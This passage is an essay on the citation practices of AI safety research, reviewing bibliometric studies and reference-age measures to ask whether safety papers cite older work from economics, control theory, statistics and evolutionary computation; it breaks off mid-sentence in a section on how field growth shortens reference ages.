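# Measuring whether AI safety papers cite older work from other fields

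## The charge of uncited earlier work, and what a citation can show

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue something their designers did not want. The field is young, and much of it grew up outside universities. Critics say that its researchers keep rediscovering ideas that older disciplines worked out long ago, giving them new names and not citing the originals. These critics mainly have in mind four disciplines, called the source fields here: economics, control theory (the engineering of systems that must stay within set limits), statistics, and evolutionary computation (programs that breed solutions to a problem by mutation and selection).

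The general complaint that AI safety papers ignore older work from other fields is hard to check, since almost any idea resembles some earlier one. It is easier to check whether another field had already studied the problem a particular paper addresses, and whether the paper cites that work. Anyone can check the citations by reading the reference list, but only someone who knows both literatures well can judge whether two problems with different names are the same. To show that the habit has improved or worsened, someone would need to make both checks on papers from at least two periods.

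The best-documented dispute over uncited earlier work concerns mechanistic interpretability, a field close to safety research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) collects public complaints about it from researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which is not one of the source fields. They had been looking inside language models for years. One of them, Belinkov, objected that a paper ignored a large body of work from roughly the previous five years, including direct precedents. Others complained that the newcomers tended to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing tools. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts the dispute, along with the mechanistic researchers' reply that their more detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Because the work Belinkov said was ignored was so recent, a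 measure of old references would have missed this dispute.

### What safety researchers study and where they publish

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, distinguishes AI safety, the broad effort to prevent harm from AI systems over their whole life, from AI alignment, the narrower technical problem of keeping a highly capable system's objectives compatible with human values even in the worst case. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five technical problems that still organise a good deal of the discussion:

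- avoiding side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase on its way across the room;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well on the objective it was given while failing at what its designers wanted;
- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when checking everything it does would cost too much;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without disastrous trials;
- distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those of its training.

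*What holds AI safety together?*, a study of co-authorship in AI safety, reports that about 5,000 papers on Google Scholar cite that one paper.

Most of the safety research now presented at conferences is on other topics. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classed 2,182 of them as safety research. Interpretability made up 34.9% of these, red-teaming (attacking a model to find out how it fails) 19.3%, and alignment training 18.2%. Control theory is clearly relevant to safe exploration but probably much less relevant to tricking a chatbot, so the field as a whole could cite little control theory without neglecting relevant work.

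Machine-learning and NLP conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ACL published 97.1% of Silva's safety papers. But researchers also post preprints (papers not yet through peer review) on the arXiv server, companies issue their own reports, and a good deal of argument happens on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which counts papers at three conferences, warns that workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts account for a large part of safety work. Researchers use these outlets partly because they are faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

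Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, thought that scattering ideas over blogs and their comment threads made "reinventing more likely". The scattering also makes reinvention harder to count, because many forum posts have no reference list. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* (2026) recalls that in 2022 research posts on LessWrong had very limited related work sections, if any. Neel Nanda's post on reverse-engineering a model that did modular arithmetic had no such section. John Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions" referred to physics and statistics but not to similar research in machine learning, the opposite of what the usual charge would lead us to expect.

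### Why 2015

Navaie traces the idea of alignment as a separate, preventive agenda to Nick Bostrom's writings of 2011 and 2014, followed by a 2015 article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark and then by *Concrete Problems*. The publication record is consistent with this account. Juric and colleagues searched three databases for work from 1985 to 2019 and found a significant increase in research from 2015. Nearly all the papers came later still. Silva counts 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) found in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* that 81.58% of publications since 1995 appeared in the last five years they covered. They searched only for the phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI", so their figure tracks use of the name and overstates how suddenly people began to study the problems.

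So a safety paper that cites something from before 2015 is almost always citing another field. Exceptions include Bostrom's books and articles and a 2013 article by Yampolskiy and Fox on safety engineering for artificial general intelligence. The other field may not be a source field, however. For example, Ronald Williams's 1992 paper on training networks by trial and error comes from machine learning.

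Older work means research from before 2015. But a fixed date makes comparisons between papers from different years misleading. An article from 2012 was four years old in 2016 and is fourteen years old in 2026, so the share of pre-2015 references would fall over that decade even if reading habits stayed the same. For comparisons across years, older work therefore means research at least ten years old when the citing paper appeared. This definition has a flaw too, which has only recently begun to matter. *Concrete Problems* turned ten in 2026, so a safety paper from this year that cites it counts as citing older work even if its authors never looked outside the field.

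### Three measures and one invented list

Suppose a 2025 safety paper on reward hacking has 40 references. To keep the arithmetic simple, every reference in a group has the same date.

| References | Number | Year | Reference age | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 22 | 2023 | 2 | Machine learning |
| Papers on incentives | 6 | 2021 | 4 | Economics |
| Textbooks and standard algorithms | 10 | 1995 | 30 | Machine learning |
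| Papers on estimation | 2 | 1985 | 40 | Statistics |

*Reference age* is the citing paper's publication year minus the cited work's publication year. The ages here add up to 448 years (22 × 2 + 6 × 4 + 10 × 30 + 2 × 40), so the mean is 11.2. The median is 2, because more than half the list dates from 2023. Depending on which number it reports, a study that gives only one can make the same author seem to read mostly old work or only very recent work.

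The *share of older work* is the fraction of references that are older, which is 12 of 40, or 30%. *Field share* is the fraction of references that belong to a given field. Economics has 6 of 40 (15%), statistics has 2 of 40 (5%), and control theory and evolutionary computation have none.

This author looks well read. The invented list has a mean reference age three times the 3.6 years that *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) found in 2025 papers on reward models, the models that score an AI system's outputs in order to train it. The list also includes a fair amount of economics. But the old references are nearly all machine learning, and none of the economics is from before 2015. A critic who said that the author had passed over the economists who did the work first would therefore be right about the list, but neither the share of older work nor the share of economics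 would show it. Testing the charge requires counting the references that are both older and from the field in question. Older economics accounts for 0 of the 40 references, and older work from all four source fields together accounts for 2 of 40, or 5%.

Even then, the zero could be misleading. The six recent economics papers might be bridging papers, written to bring economists' results to AI researchers. If so, the author did learn from older economics indirectly, but the count leaves out the original papers.

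Researchers already compute measures like these for science at large. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026) defines reference age in the same way and leaves out any paper for which valid years exist for fewer than ten linked references or for less than half of the linked list. It also scores the mix of disciplines in a list with the Gini–Simpson index,

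$$D = 1 - \sum_k q_k^2,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of references from subfield $k$. The index is the chance that two references drawn at random, with replacement, come from different subfields. If machine learning counts as a single subfield, the invented list scores 1 − (0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.335. For the present question that number is nearly useless. Swap the six economics papers for six on marine biology and it stays at 0.335. Someone testing whether safety researchers read economists has to count economists.

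A field's share of citations depends on how the field is defined. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) attributes 30% of machine learning's citations to statistical disciplines, but that group includes statistical and nonlinear physics as well as statistics and probability. The figure is also for machine learning in general, so it can't be taken as the share for safety papers.

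### Cited, engaged with, or owed a citation

People arguing about missing references tend to treat three questions as one: whether a paper cites the older work, whether its authors engage with that work by using, testing or disputing it, and whether they should have cited it. Counting citations answers only the first question, with some error from sorting papers and references incorrectly.

Judging whether a paper engages with the work it cites requires reading the paper, and where someone has done this, the gap between citing and engaging is wide. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorted papers in AI safety and AI ethics by how they treated the other field, and classed most of those that referred to it as disengaged. Of the safety papers that referred to ethics, 6.7% engaged through "compartmentalized coexistence", the main form of engagement, and 0.9% confronted ethics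 directly. Ethics is not one of the source fields, but counting references there would have badly overstated how much the two groups engaged with each other. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections*, written by someone who has reviewed for machine-learning conferences since 2022, makes a similar complaint that many related-work sections misrepresent the papers they cite or suggest that their writers read only the abstracts.

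Researchers can also use earlier work without citing it, as they do every day with Bayes's theorem. A missing reference may mean that the researchers had never heard of the work, or that they considered it common knowledge.

People disagree about when a paper *ought* to have cited earlier work. A commenter on *Alignment gaps*, a forum review of what alignment papers leave uncited, compared some of the review's demands to asking why a paper on human psychology did not cite one on mice. The former advocate of related-work sections goes further and holds that people who dismissed safety work as "already done in 1985" were generally wrong, although the older literature often had useful ideas.

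One fair standard is whether knowing the earlier work would have changed the paper, and sometimes a researcher can test that directly. Gehrmann did so with a benchmark that tests how well reward models judge translations. Its creators had concluded that the hard cases called for more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried any of the metrics that translation researchers already used. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a small model from 2022. It scored 86 on English-to-Chinese translations, against 80 for OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o, and came within a point of the best large model on English to German. It did clearly worse on translations into English, with 59 against 71 from German and 59 against 77 from Chinese. So the omission mattered for two of the four language directions, which counting references could not have shown.

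### What evidence exists

Several kinds of evidence bear on the charge. Some researchers have counted safety papers and sorted them by topic, which shows the size of the literature but not what its authors read. Others have measured how old the references are in NLP papers or in AI papers as a whole, and what share come from each field, but these results apply to safety only by analogy. The reference lists of individual safety papers are direct evidence about those papers, but critics choose their examples because something is missing from them. Reviewers and critics also describe what they think authors overlook.

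No published study appears to measure how often AI safety papers cite pre-2015 work from economics, control theory, statistics or evolutionary computation. *What holds AI safety together?* seriously considered adding citations to its co-authorship maps but found no way of doing so that made sense. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers 55,794 conference papers and leaves citation networks to future work. The closest is Gehrmann's analysis of the references in up to 300 papers a year on reward models and on the metrics for evaluating generated text. Citations from one area to the other made up less than 10% of the total. But Gehrmann identified the areas by keywords in titles and abstracts, cautions against relying on the exact numbers, and did not look at any of the four fields named above.

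## Existing counts of AI safety research and what they leave out

Researchers have been counting AI safety papers since at least 2020, and their totals differ widely. *The state of global AI safety research*, a summary from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimates that about 30,000 safety-related articles came out between 2017 and 2022. The group that mapped co-authorship, and could find no sensible way to add citations to its maps, also said it was describing AI safety research but used 200 papers from 2015 to 2025.

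Most of these studies recorded what the papers were about or who wrote them. Some also recorded how often the papers were cited. According to ETO, the average safety article has received 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. But the criticism of safety researchers is about which works they cite, and a highly cited paper can cite nothing from outside its own field. None of the studies sorted the cited works by age or source field, although the researchers in two of them already had citation data.

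### Counts from 2020 to 2022

Juric and colleagues built their corpus from thirteen search queries, most of which covered one topic each. They adjusted the queries on the Scopus database until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, then ran them on Web of Science and Google Scholar. For reward hacking, they searched for "reward hacking", "wireheading", "reward tampering" or "reward gaming", combined with "AI". An economist writing about badly designed bonuses would use none of these words. Earlier work of that kind could therefore appear only in the reference lists of the papers they found, and they did not examine those lists.

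Evolutionary computation, one of the source fields, was well represented in the corpus itself. Juric and colleagues counted the articles' keywords and found "genetic algorithms", the field's best-known branch, 738 times and "fuzzy systems", another older engineering term, 929 times. Most of these articles probably came from the broad queries for "explainable" and "interpretable" AI, since reward hacking was one of the low-volume topics. A count of references in this corpus would probably have found plenty of older work on evolutionary computation, but it would have provided very little evidence about whether the people writing on reward hacking had read any of it.

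CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, grouped the world's research publications into clusters by their citation links, then looked for clusters on three topics: robustness, interpretability and reward learning (in which a system learns its objective instead of having it written down). It examined how fast the clusters had grown, which countries were active in them and which publications had been influential, but not which other fields the papers cited. The method may also miss some of the papers that matter most here, because it could place a safety paper that mainly cites control theory in a control-theory cluster and leave it out of the safety count.

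Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, came closer to having the right data. They extended an existing bibliography to 707 alignment papers on arXiv and added 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. Annual output across the two had grown from fewer than 20 items in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. They then collected the 1,679 arXiv papers that the 707 cited and that were not themselves about alignment.

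The 1,679 papers are the outside work alignment researchers were citing, or at least the part of it on arXiv. Kirchner and colleagues used them to train a classifier to tell alignment papers from the papers they cite. Given one of each, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. They did not report how old the cited papers were or which disciplines they came from. Doing so would have helped only a little, because arXiv opened in 1991 and few older economics or control papers were ever uploaded to it.

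They also used the classifier to search arXiv's AI section for alignment papers they had missed. Because it had learned to give low scores to papers resembling the cited outside work, it may have excluded the safety papers closest to other fields. Anyone using the enlarged dataset to count references would need to check whether those papers are missing.

### A systematic review that found parallels with control theory

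Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, wanted to show that safety research is much broader than the debate about human extinction. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined three kinds of term in the title, abstract or keywords:

- a term for AI or machine learning;
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align";
- a term for some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete".

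The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. Snowball sampling, which follows citation links outward from 11 influential papers, added 117. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, that gave no safety motivation, or that applied only to one narrow use. That left 383, which they read in full and labelled by the risk each addressed and the method it used.

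The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which includes papers on existential risk and theoretical work on agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction. A map of terms that often occur together had four clusters, one of which was about controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments. About a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs. Some of these proofs used Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to show that a system is stable.

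Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety grew naturally out of older safety engineering. They write that the cluster on constrained agents "directly mirrors the principles of control theory". This resemblance doesn't show whether the papers in that cluster cite control theorists. AI safety researchers may have learned from the earlier work or arrived at the same ideas independently. The review can't be used to tell which happened, because it recorded only the citations each paper received, not the ones it made.

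The search terms also favoured subjects in which ideas from the source fields are standard. Statisticians call a method robust if a few extreme data points don't distort its results much, and control engineers call a controller robust if it still works when their model of the machine is somewhat wrong. A search for "robust" was therefore bound to find papers close to both traditions. The rule against narrow applications had the opposite effect, probably excluding some control papers about one kind of robot or vehicle. The review also included few preprints and no forum posts.

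### Co-authorship in place of citations

More recent studies focus on the division between AI safety and AI ethics, the field concerned with fairness, accountability and the present-day harms of AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on hand-labelled papers, the safety list had a false positive rate of 41.3%, so they used a language model to judge from each remaining title and abstract whether safety or ethics was the main topic. This left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

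Roytburg and Miller used keywords to classify 2,874 of the papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as a mixture. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. Of these links, 83.1% stayed within safety or within ethics. The figure was 73.5% for safety alone and 68.2% for ethics alone.

The three percentages are exactly consistent if every tie joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. But 2,328 of the authors, just over half, had a mixed record. It seems that Roytburg and Miller either left them out of the calculation or assigned each to a side. So the 83.1% probably doesn't describe all the collaboration in the network, and it's unclear how the calculation treated these mixed authors, who are the most likely to work across the divide between safety and ethics.

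Roytburg and Miller give several reasons for studying co-authors instead of citations:

- Co-authorship is established practice in studies of scientific networks.
- Writing a paper together is the most direct sign that people engage fully with each other's research.
- AI papers have many authors, so the network is dense enough to analyse.
- Citation data is noisy, is an imperfect sign of how readers received a work, and runs in only one direction.

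These are good reasons if the question is whether two living communities work together, but they don't apply to older work. A 2025 paper on reward hacking can't be co-authored with an economist who died in 1990, but it can cite that economist's work. Citations run in one direction, which makes them awkward for studying collaboration but suitable for studying the influence of earlier work. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their method misses the kind of influence citations would capture, and that socially separate communities can still share some ideas.

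The doctoral students behind the 200-paper co-authorship study chose their papers by hand. They began with landmark papers and checked their choices against expert reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in a safety textbook. They had considered quantitative criteria but worried that keywords would distort the picture of such a fragmented field. When they posted their maps and asked for comments, one reader suggested complementing them with a citation analysis and pointed out that the selection reflected what a particular community treats as its canon. Another thought that adding the papers listed by research training programmes would bring the total to between 400 and 500. The students agreed that they should compare their results with those from a larger, less selective corpus.

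### Studies that examined the papers themselves

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, also by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, comes closer than any other study to counting cross-field references in safety papers. It compares 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. The safety papers comprise the collection from their earlier review and additional papers, including preprints, from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. A language model checked each paper for any reference to the other field, using the full text for all but 19. It found no reference to ethics in 60% of the safety papers and no reference to safety in 75% of the ethics papers.

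The model also scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their scores when persuaded, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures don't independently confirm the model's scores, because the human raters had already seen its reasons.

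Even if the 60% figure is accurate, it is based on a yes-or-no classification of each paper. A paper with one passing mention of ethics counts the same as a paper with thirty ethics references, and a cited work from 1985 counts the same as one from last year. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that when two fields work separately, researchers in one may "rediscover" ideas from the other without citing them, but they did not measure how often this happens.

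In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 87% relied, openly or implicitly, on utility maximisation, which treats what people want as a single quantity to make as large as possible. They trace this idea to economics, along with the related assumption that people's choices reveal their values. When pairs of raters judged whether a paper relied on utility maximisation, they agreed 84.2% of the time.

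The way Smart and colleagues chose the papers made a high figure likely. They started with four well-known papers, including those that established training from human feedback, and selected from the papers that cited them. In that kind of training, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to score as highly as possible on those predictions. Smart and colleagues say the result is not surprising. They did not count how many of the 94 papers cite an economist. Even if hardly any do, the idea has been in AI textbooks for decades, so it may count as common knowledge.

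Navaie has announced what sounds like the missing study, a preregistered "bibliometric baseline" for alignment research. Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. The plan is to draw at least 30 papers at random from four areas of alignment and have two people code each one. So far Navaie has coded a pilot of ten papers alone, marking whether each one had five features:

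| Feature | Papers with it |
|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 |
| Meets the standard for openness and disclosure | 1 of 10 |
| Cites an independent check of its central claim | 0 of 10 |
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 |

Only the third feature involves citations, and it concerns replications, outside audits and tests by external red teams. New papers can't easily have this feature, since other researchers usually can't replicate a result before it appears. None of the ten papers had it, and the 95% confidence interval runs up to 27.8%. None of the five features concerns the age or field of a paper's references, so the full study won't show whether AI safety papers cite older work from other fields either, unless Navaie adds to the plan.

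### How the choice of papers changes the answer

Suppose someone now took one of these corpora and counted the references to older control theory. The result would depend heavily on which corpus they picked. Here is an example with invented numbers. Say that papers on safe control devote 12% of their references to older control theory, that all other safety papers devote 0.5%, and that every reference list is the same length. A keyword search might return a corpus in which 40 papers out of 100 are about safe control. A hand-picked list of famous alignment papers might have 2 out of 100. The share of references going to older control theory is then:

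- keyword corpus: 0.40 × 12% + 0.60 × 0.5% = 5.1%
- hand-picked corpus: 0.02 × 12% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.73%

The two researchers' figures for how often safety papers cite control theory would differ by a factor of seven, even though citation practices were the same.

A change in the mix of papers can also produce a false trend. If safe-control papers fell from 40 to 5 in every 100 because thousands of people had started writing about chatbots, control theory's share in the keyword corpus would drop from 5.1% to about 1.1%. Safety researchers would seem to be forgetting control theory, though each kind of paper cited it as often as before. Something like this may have happened, since most of the recent safety papers in Silva's count are on topics far from control theory.

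In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's comparison of AI safety with ethics, the mix of topics affected how engaged the two fields looked. Robustness against attacks and errors was a subject of 20.19% of the papers they classed as disengaged from the other field, but of none of the 59 that seriously tried to connect safety and ethics and none of the 32 that attacked the other side. Dropping every robustness paper would therefore have made the two fields look more engaged with each other. Dropping robustness papers from a measure of engagement with control theory and statistics would probably have the opposite effect, since they are among the papers most likely to cite those fields.

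Filters can also remove the papers that matter most. Roytburg and Miller told their language model to reject surveys that made no new contribution to safety or ethics, and papers that merely applied AI to another domain. Many bridging papers are surveys, and the model could easily have rejected one that explained control theory to safety researchers. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) uses a corpus that is narrow for another reason. All of its papers come from the ACL Anthology, the archive of language-processing research, where a paper on keeping a robot arm within safe limits would rarely appear. Annotators read 790 titles and abstracts and found 497 papers about alignment, of which 281 went into the final analysis of what researchers wanted to align systems with.

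In a small corpus, a single paper can substantially change the share of papers that cite older work. *Out of Control* (2025) argues that alignment needs formal control theory, and it cites several control textbooks, including a 1995 edition. If nine papers cited no older control theory, adding this one as a tenth would raise the share from zero to 10%. In a corpus of 200, it would add half a percentage point.

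Studies outside safety research have sorted references by field and by age. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* attributes 20% of the literature cited in AI and machine learning to engineering disciplines, which include electrical engineering as well as control. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* sorts references into those up to 7 years old, 8 to 19 years old, and 20 or more years old. The table below covers the studies of safety papers.

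| Study | What it counted | Years covered | References analysed by age? | References analysed by field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Papers per topic, article keywords | 1985–2019 | No | No |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Papers and posts, authors, topics | 2012–2022 | No | No; cited papers used only to train a classifier |
| ETO | Articles, countries, citations received | 2017–2022 | No | No |
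| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Risks, methods, citations received | Up to November 2023 | No | No |
| Roytburg and Miller | Co-authorship ties | 2020–2025 | No | No |
| Co-authorship study of 200 papers | Co-authorship ties | 2015–2025 | No | No |
| *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* | Topics, engagement between safety and ethics | Up to July 2025 | No | Only whether a paper refers to the other field |
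| Smart and colleagues | Assumptions about human values | 2016–2024 | No | No |
| Navaie | Five features of ten papers | Pilot reported in 2026 | No | No |

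## What citation studies of language-processing and AI papers found

NLP researchers have measured several times how old the references in their field's papers are and which fields they come from. Nobody has done this for AI safety. NLP is the closest comparison because much of today's safety research is about language models and appears at the same conferences. However, the main studies' data end between 2021 and 2023, so they miss the recent surge in safety papers. Researchers also disagree about whether the results show a loss of interest in old work or only the effect of rapid growth.

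### Older references rose until 2014, then fell

In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) used the Semantic Scholar database to look up the references of 71,568 papers from the ACL Anthology. About 62% of the references were to work from the previous five years and about 17% to work more than ten years old. The mean reference age was 6.01 years. Papers were cited most one year after publication, and their citations then halved about every four years.

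The share of references at least ten years old rose from 1990 to 2014, apart from a dip around 2000, and reached about 30%. By 2021 it had fallen to about 17.5%, a historical low. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to the huge increase in papers and to the arrival of deep learning and then transformers, the design behind current language models, but they did not test either explanation.

Reference lists also grew by about 42% between 2014 and 2021. Suppose a typical paper had 20 references in 2014, six of them older. Its 2021 counterpart would have about 28, five of them older. The share of older work fell by more than 40%, but the number of older works per paper fell by only about a sixth. Reporting only the share would make the change in reading habits look much bigger than reporting the number.

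The age of cited work varied widely within NLP. Papers with "word alignment" or "dependency parsing" in their titles cited relatively old work, while those with "language models" or "question answering" cited some of the newest. The average for NLP therefore probably overstates how old the references in safety papers are. Highly cited papers also tended to cite more recent work than less-cited ones did, which was not true in the 1990s. Singh and colleagues worry that newcomers will copy the highly cited papers.

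The paper also introduces an index of "citation age diversity", but the published formula gives its highest value when every paper has the same mean reference age, which is the opposite of diversity. The shares and mean ages are therefore safer to use. Singh and colleagues say that none of these figures directly measures neglect.

### References to other fields

In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) examined about 3.1 million references in 76,745 NLP papers. They sorted the cited papers into 23 fields using a classifier with 86% accuracy. Computer science's share of the references rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Over the whole period, linguistics received 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%.

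The Citation Field Diversity Index expresses this as a single number. It is the Gini–Simpson index again (1 minus the sum of the squared shares), applied to whole fields instead of subfields. The example below uses the real computer science shares for 1990 and 2020, with invented shares for the other fields to make up the remainder.

| Year | Computer science | Linguistics | Mathematics | Psychology | Index |
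|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 54% | 30% | 10% | 6% | 0.60 |
| 2020 | 83% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 0.30 |

The first row comes from 1 − (0.54² + 0.30² + 0.10² + 0.06²). Nearly all the change comes from the computer science column, because squaring gives the largest field most of the weight.

Wahle and colleagues report that the index for NLP fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but other passages in the same paper are not quite consistent with this. In one, the diversity of the references NLP papers make fell by only 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, which would leave it at around 0.4. In another, 0.31 is the final value for the citations NLP papers *receive*. If 83% of references go to one field, the index can't be higher than 1 − 0.83² = 0.31, however the rest are divided, so the fall to 0.31 fits the reported shares better than the smaller fall does. Both versions show a decline, and the shares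 are easier to interpret than the index.

The index could even fall when papers cite more work from the four source fields. Evolutionary computation would normally count as computer science, so an NLP author who replaced three linguistics references with three on genetic algorithms would lower the score. Statistics has no category of its own and falls mostly under mathematics. Mathematics and psychology both grew as a share of the references outside computer science, and most of that growth came from linguistics' share. NLP authors may therefore have been citing more statistics in the same decades that the overall diversity of their citations was falling.

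The share of NLP papers' references that go to other NLP papers also rose, from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020. Even so, by 2022 NLP had only reached the average for all 23 fields. Part of the rise may be because NLP had little work of its own to cite when it was young. Wahle and colleagues suggest that authors may also cite an NLP paper that already draws on outside work and see no need to cite the original. A count of references would make this second-hand citation look like a loss of interest in other fields.

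From 1990 to 2014, the share of references to older work in NLP papers grew, while the share to work outside computer science shrank. Citing a larger share of older work therefore doesn't imply citing a larger share of work from other fields.

Studies of AI as a whole disagree about whether the field now cites other disciplines less. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced AI's references back to 1950. It found that early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most, and that AI had come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, which covered 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences, found that reliance on outside disciplines grew between 2000 and 2024. The disagreement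 may come from where each study draws the boundary of AI. For example, one study might count a citation to an engineering journal on signal processing as outside the field, while another might count it as within computing.

### Comparisons with other fields, and newer papers

*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) examined whether fields other than NLP had also stopped citing older work. It covers 20 fields from 1980 to 2023. The sample was 1% of the papers in each field, or at least 30,000, from OpenAlex, a database of about 240 million papers. NLP had the lowest mean reference age, at 9.44 years, but medicine was almost the same at 9.47. The mean was 9.63 years in machine learning, 10.40 in economics, 11.52 in mathematics and 14.90 in history.

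Many fields had recently begun to cite older work less, and NLP seems to be an extreme case. NLP's share of references over ten years old had fallen 12.8% from its 2015 peak, compared with declines of 5.5% in machine learning and 2.2% in the average field.

*Citation Amnesia* also comes close to combining age with field, because it reports the average age of the work that NLP papers cite in each discipline. The cited mathematics and linguistics papers are about 13 years old, but the engineering papers are only 4.1 years old. Control theory belongs to engineering, so if AI safety papers follow the same pattern, they could cite a fair amount of engineering work and still miss the classic work on control. But the NLP figure covers engineering of all kinds, and probably very little of the cited work is control theory.

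Mean ages from different studies are hard to compare. Singh and colleagues' figure for NLP is more than three years below the one from OpenAlex, which is based on different papers and a different definition of NLP. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found still lower ages in a dataset of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. For papers published between 2018 and 2022, the mean was 4.79 years for company-funded papers and 5.03 for unfunded ones. Companies do a good deal of safety research, but this three-month difference suggests that their funding explains very little of any tendency in safety papers to cite recent work.

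One of these comparisons involves reward models, which are part of safety research. Gehrmann found that 62.2% of the references in 2025 papers on reward models were less than two years old, compared with 46.8% in papers on evaluation metrics. Reward models are the newer and faster-growing subject. The difficulty of the problem probably doesn't explain the difference, because both groups were building models to score text.

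*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined the separation between fields using 32,559 papers published between 2015 and 2024 at NLP conferences, computer vision conferences and NeurIPS, which represented machine learning. From 2022 to 2024, papers in each group were linked to their own group 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would have been if authors chose among all the papers at random.

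A program built those links from similarities between papers and from sentences in which authors stated a limitation, disputed a claim or suggested future work, so the links are not citations. Muntakim and colleagues then repeated the calculation with 138,049 real citations and got ratios of 2.0 to 2.3. The ratio for machine learning was 2.26. Machine-learning papers make up 28.7% of the collection, so about 65% of their citations (2.26 × 28.7%) went to other machine-learning papers. By the same arithmetic, about 82% of the citations in NLP papers went to other NLP papers and about 2% went to computer vision papers.

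These percentages exclude references to papers outside the collection, which has nothing from before 2015. That left the median paper with only four references. The study is therefore good evidence that neighbouring parts of AI seldom cite one another, but it can't show whether any of them cite economists.

### How growth shortens reference lists' memory

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, object that short reference ages are normal in any fast-growing field. They collected about 300,000 papers posted on arXiv between 2013 and 2022 in 15 subject categories and calculated the mean reference age for each year. Six of the categories are shown here.

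| Category | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| NLP | 10.9 | 6.15 |
| Computer vision | 9.54 | 5.93 |
| Machine learning | 10.91 | 7.61 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 12.95 | 14.23 |
| Statistical methodology | 13.26 | 14.68 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.93 | 17.17 |

Reference ages fell in the fast-growing AI categories and rose in several slower-growing ones. The economics figures for 2020 to 2022, which would have been a useful comparison, are identical to those for statistical finance, which looks like a copying error. Nguyen and Eger also report that under 4% of NLP references were at least ten years old in 2022. That is hard to reconcile with their own mean reference age of 6.15 years or with Singh and colleagues' figure of 17.5% for 2021, so the means are the better evidence.

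A simple model shows why growth has this effect. Suppose that the number of papers published each year grows at a steady rate $g$, and that authors pick their references at random from everything published so far. The number of available papers of age $a$ is then proportional to $e^{-ga}$, and the share of references more than ten years old is

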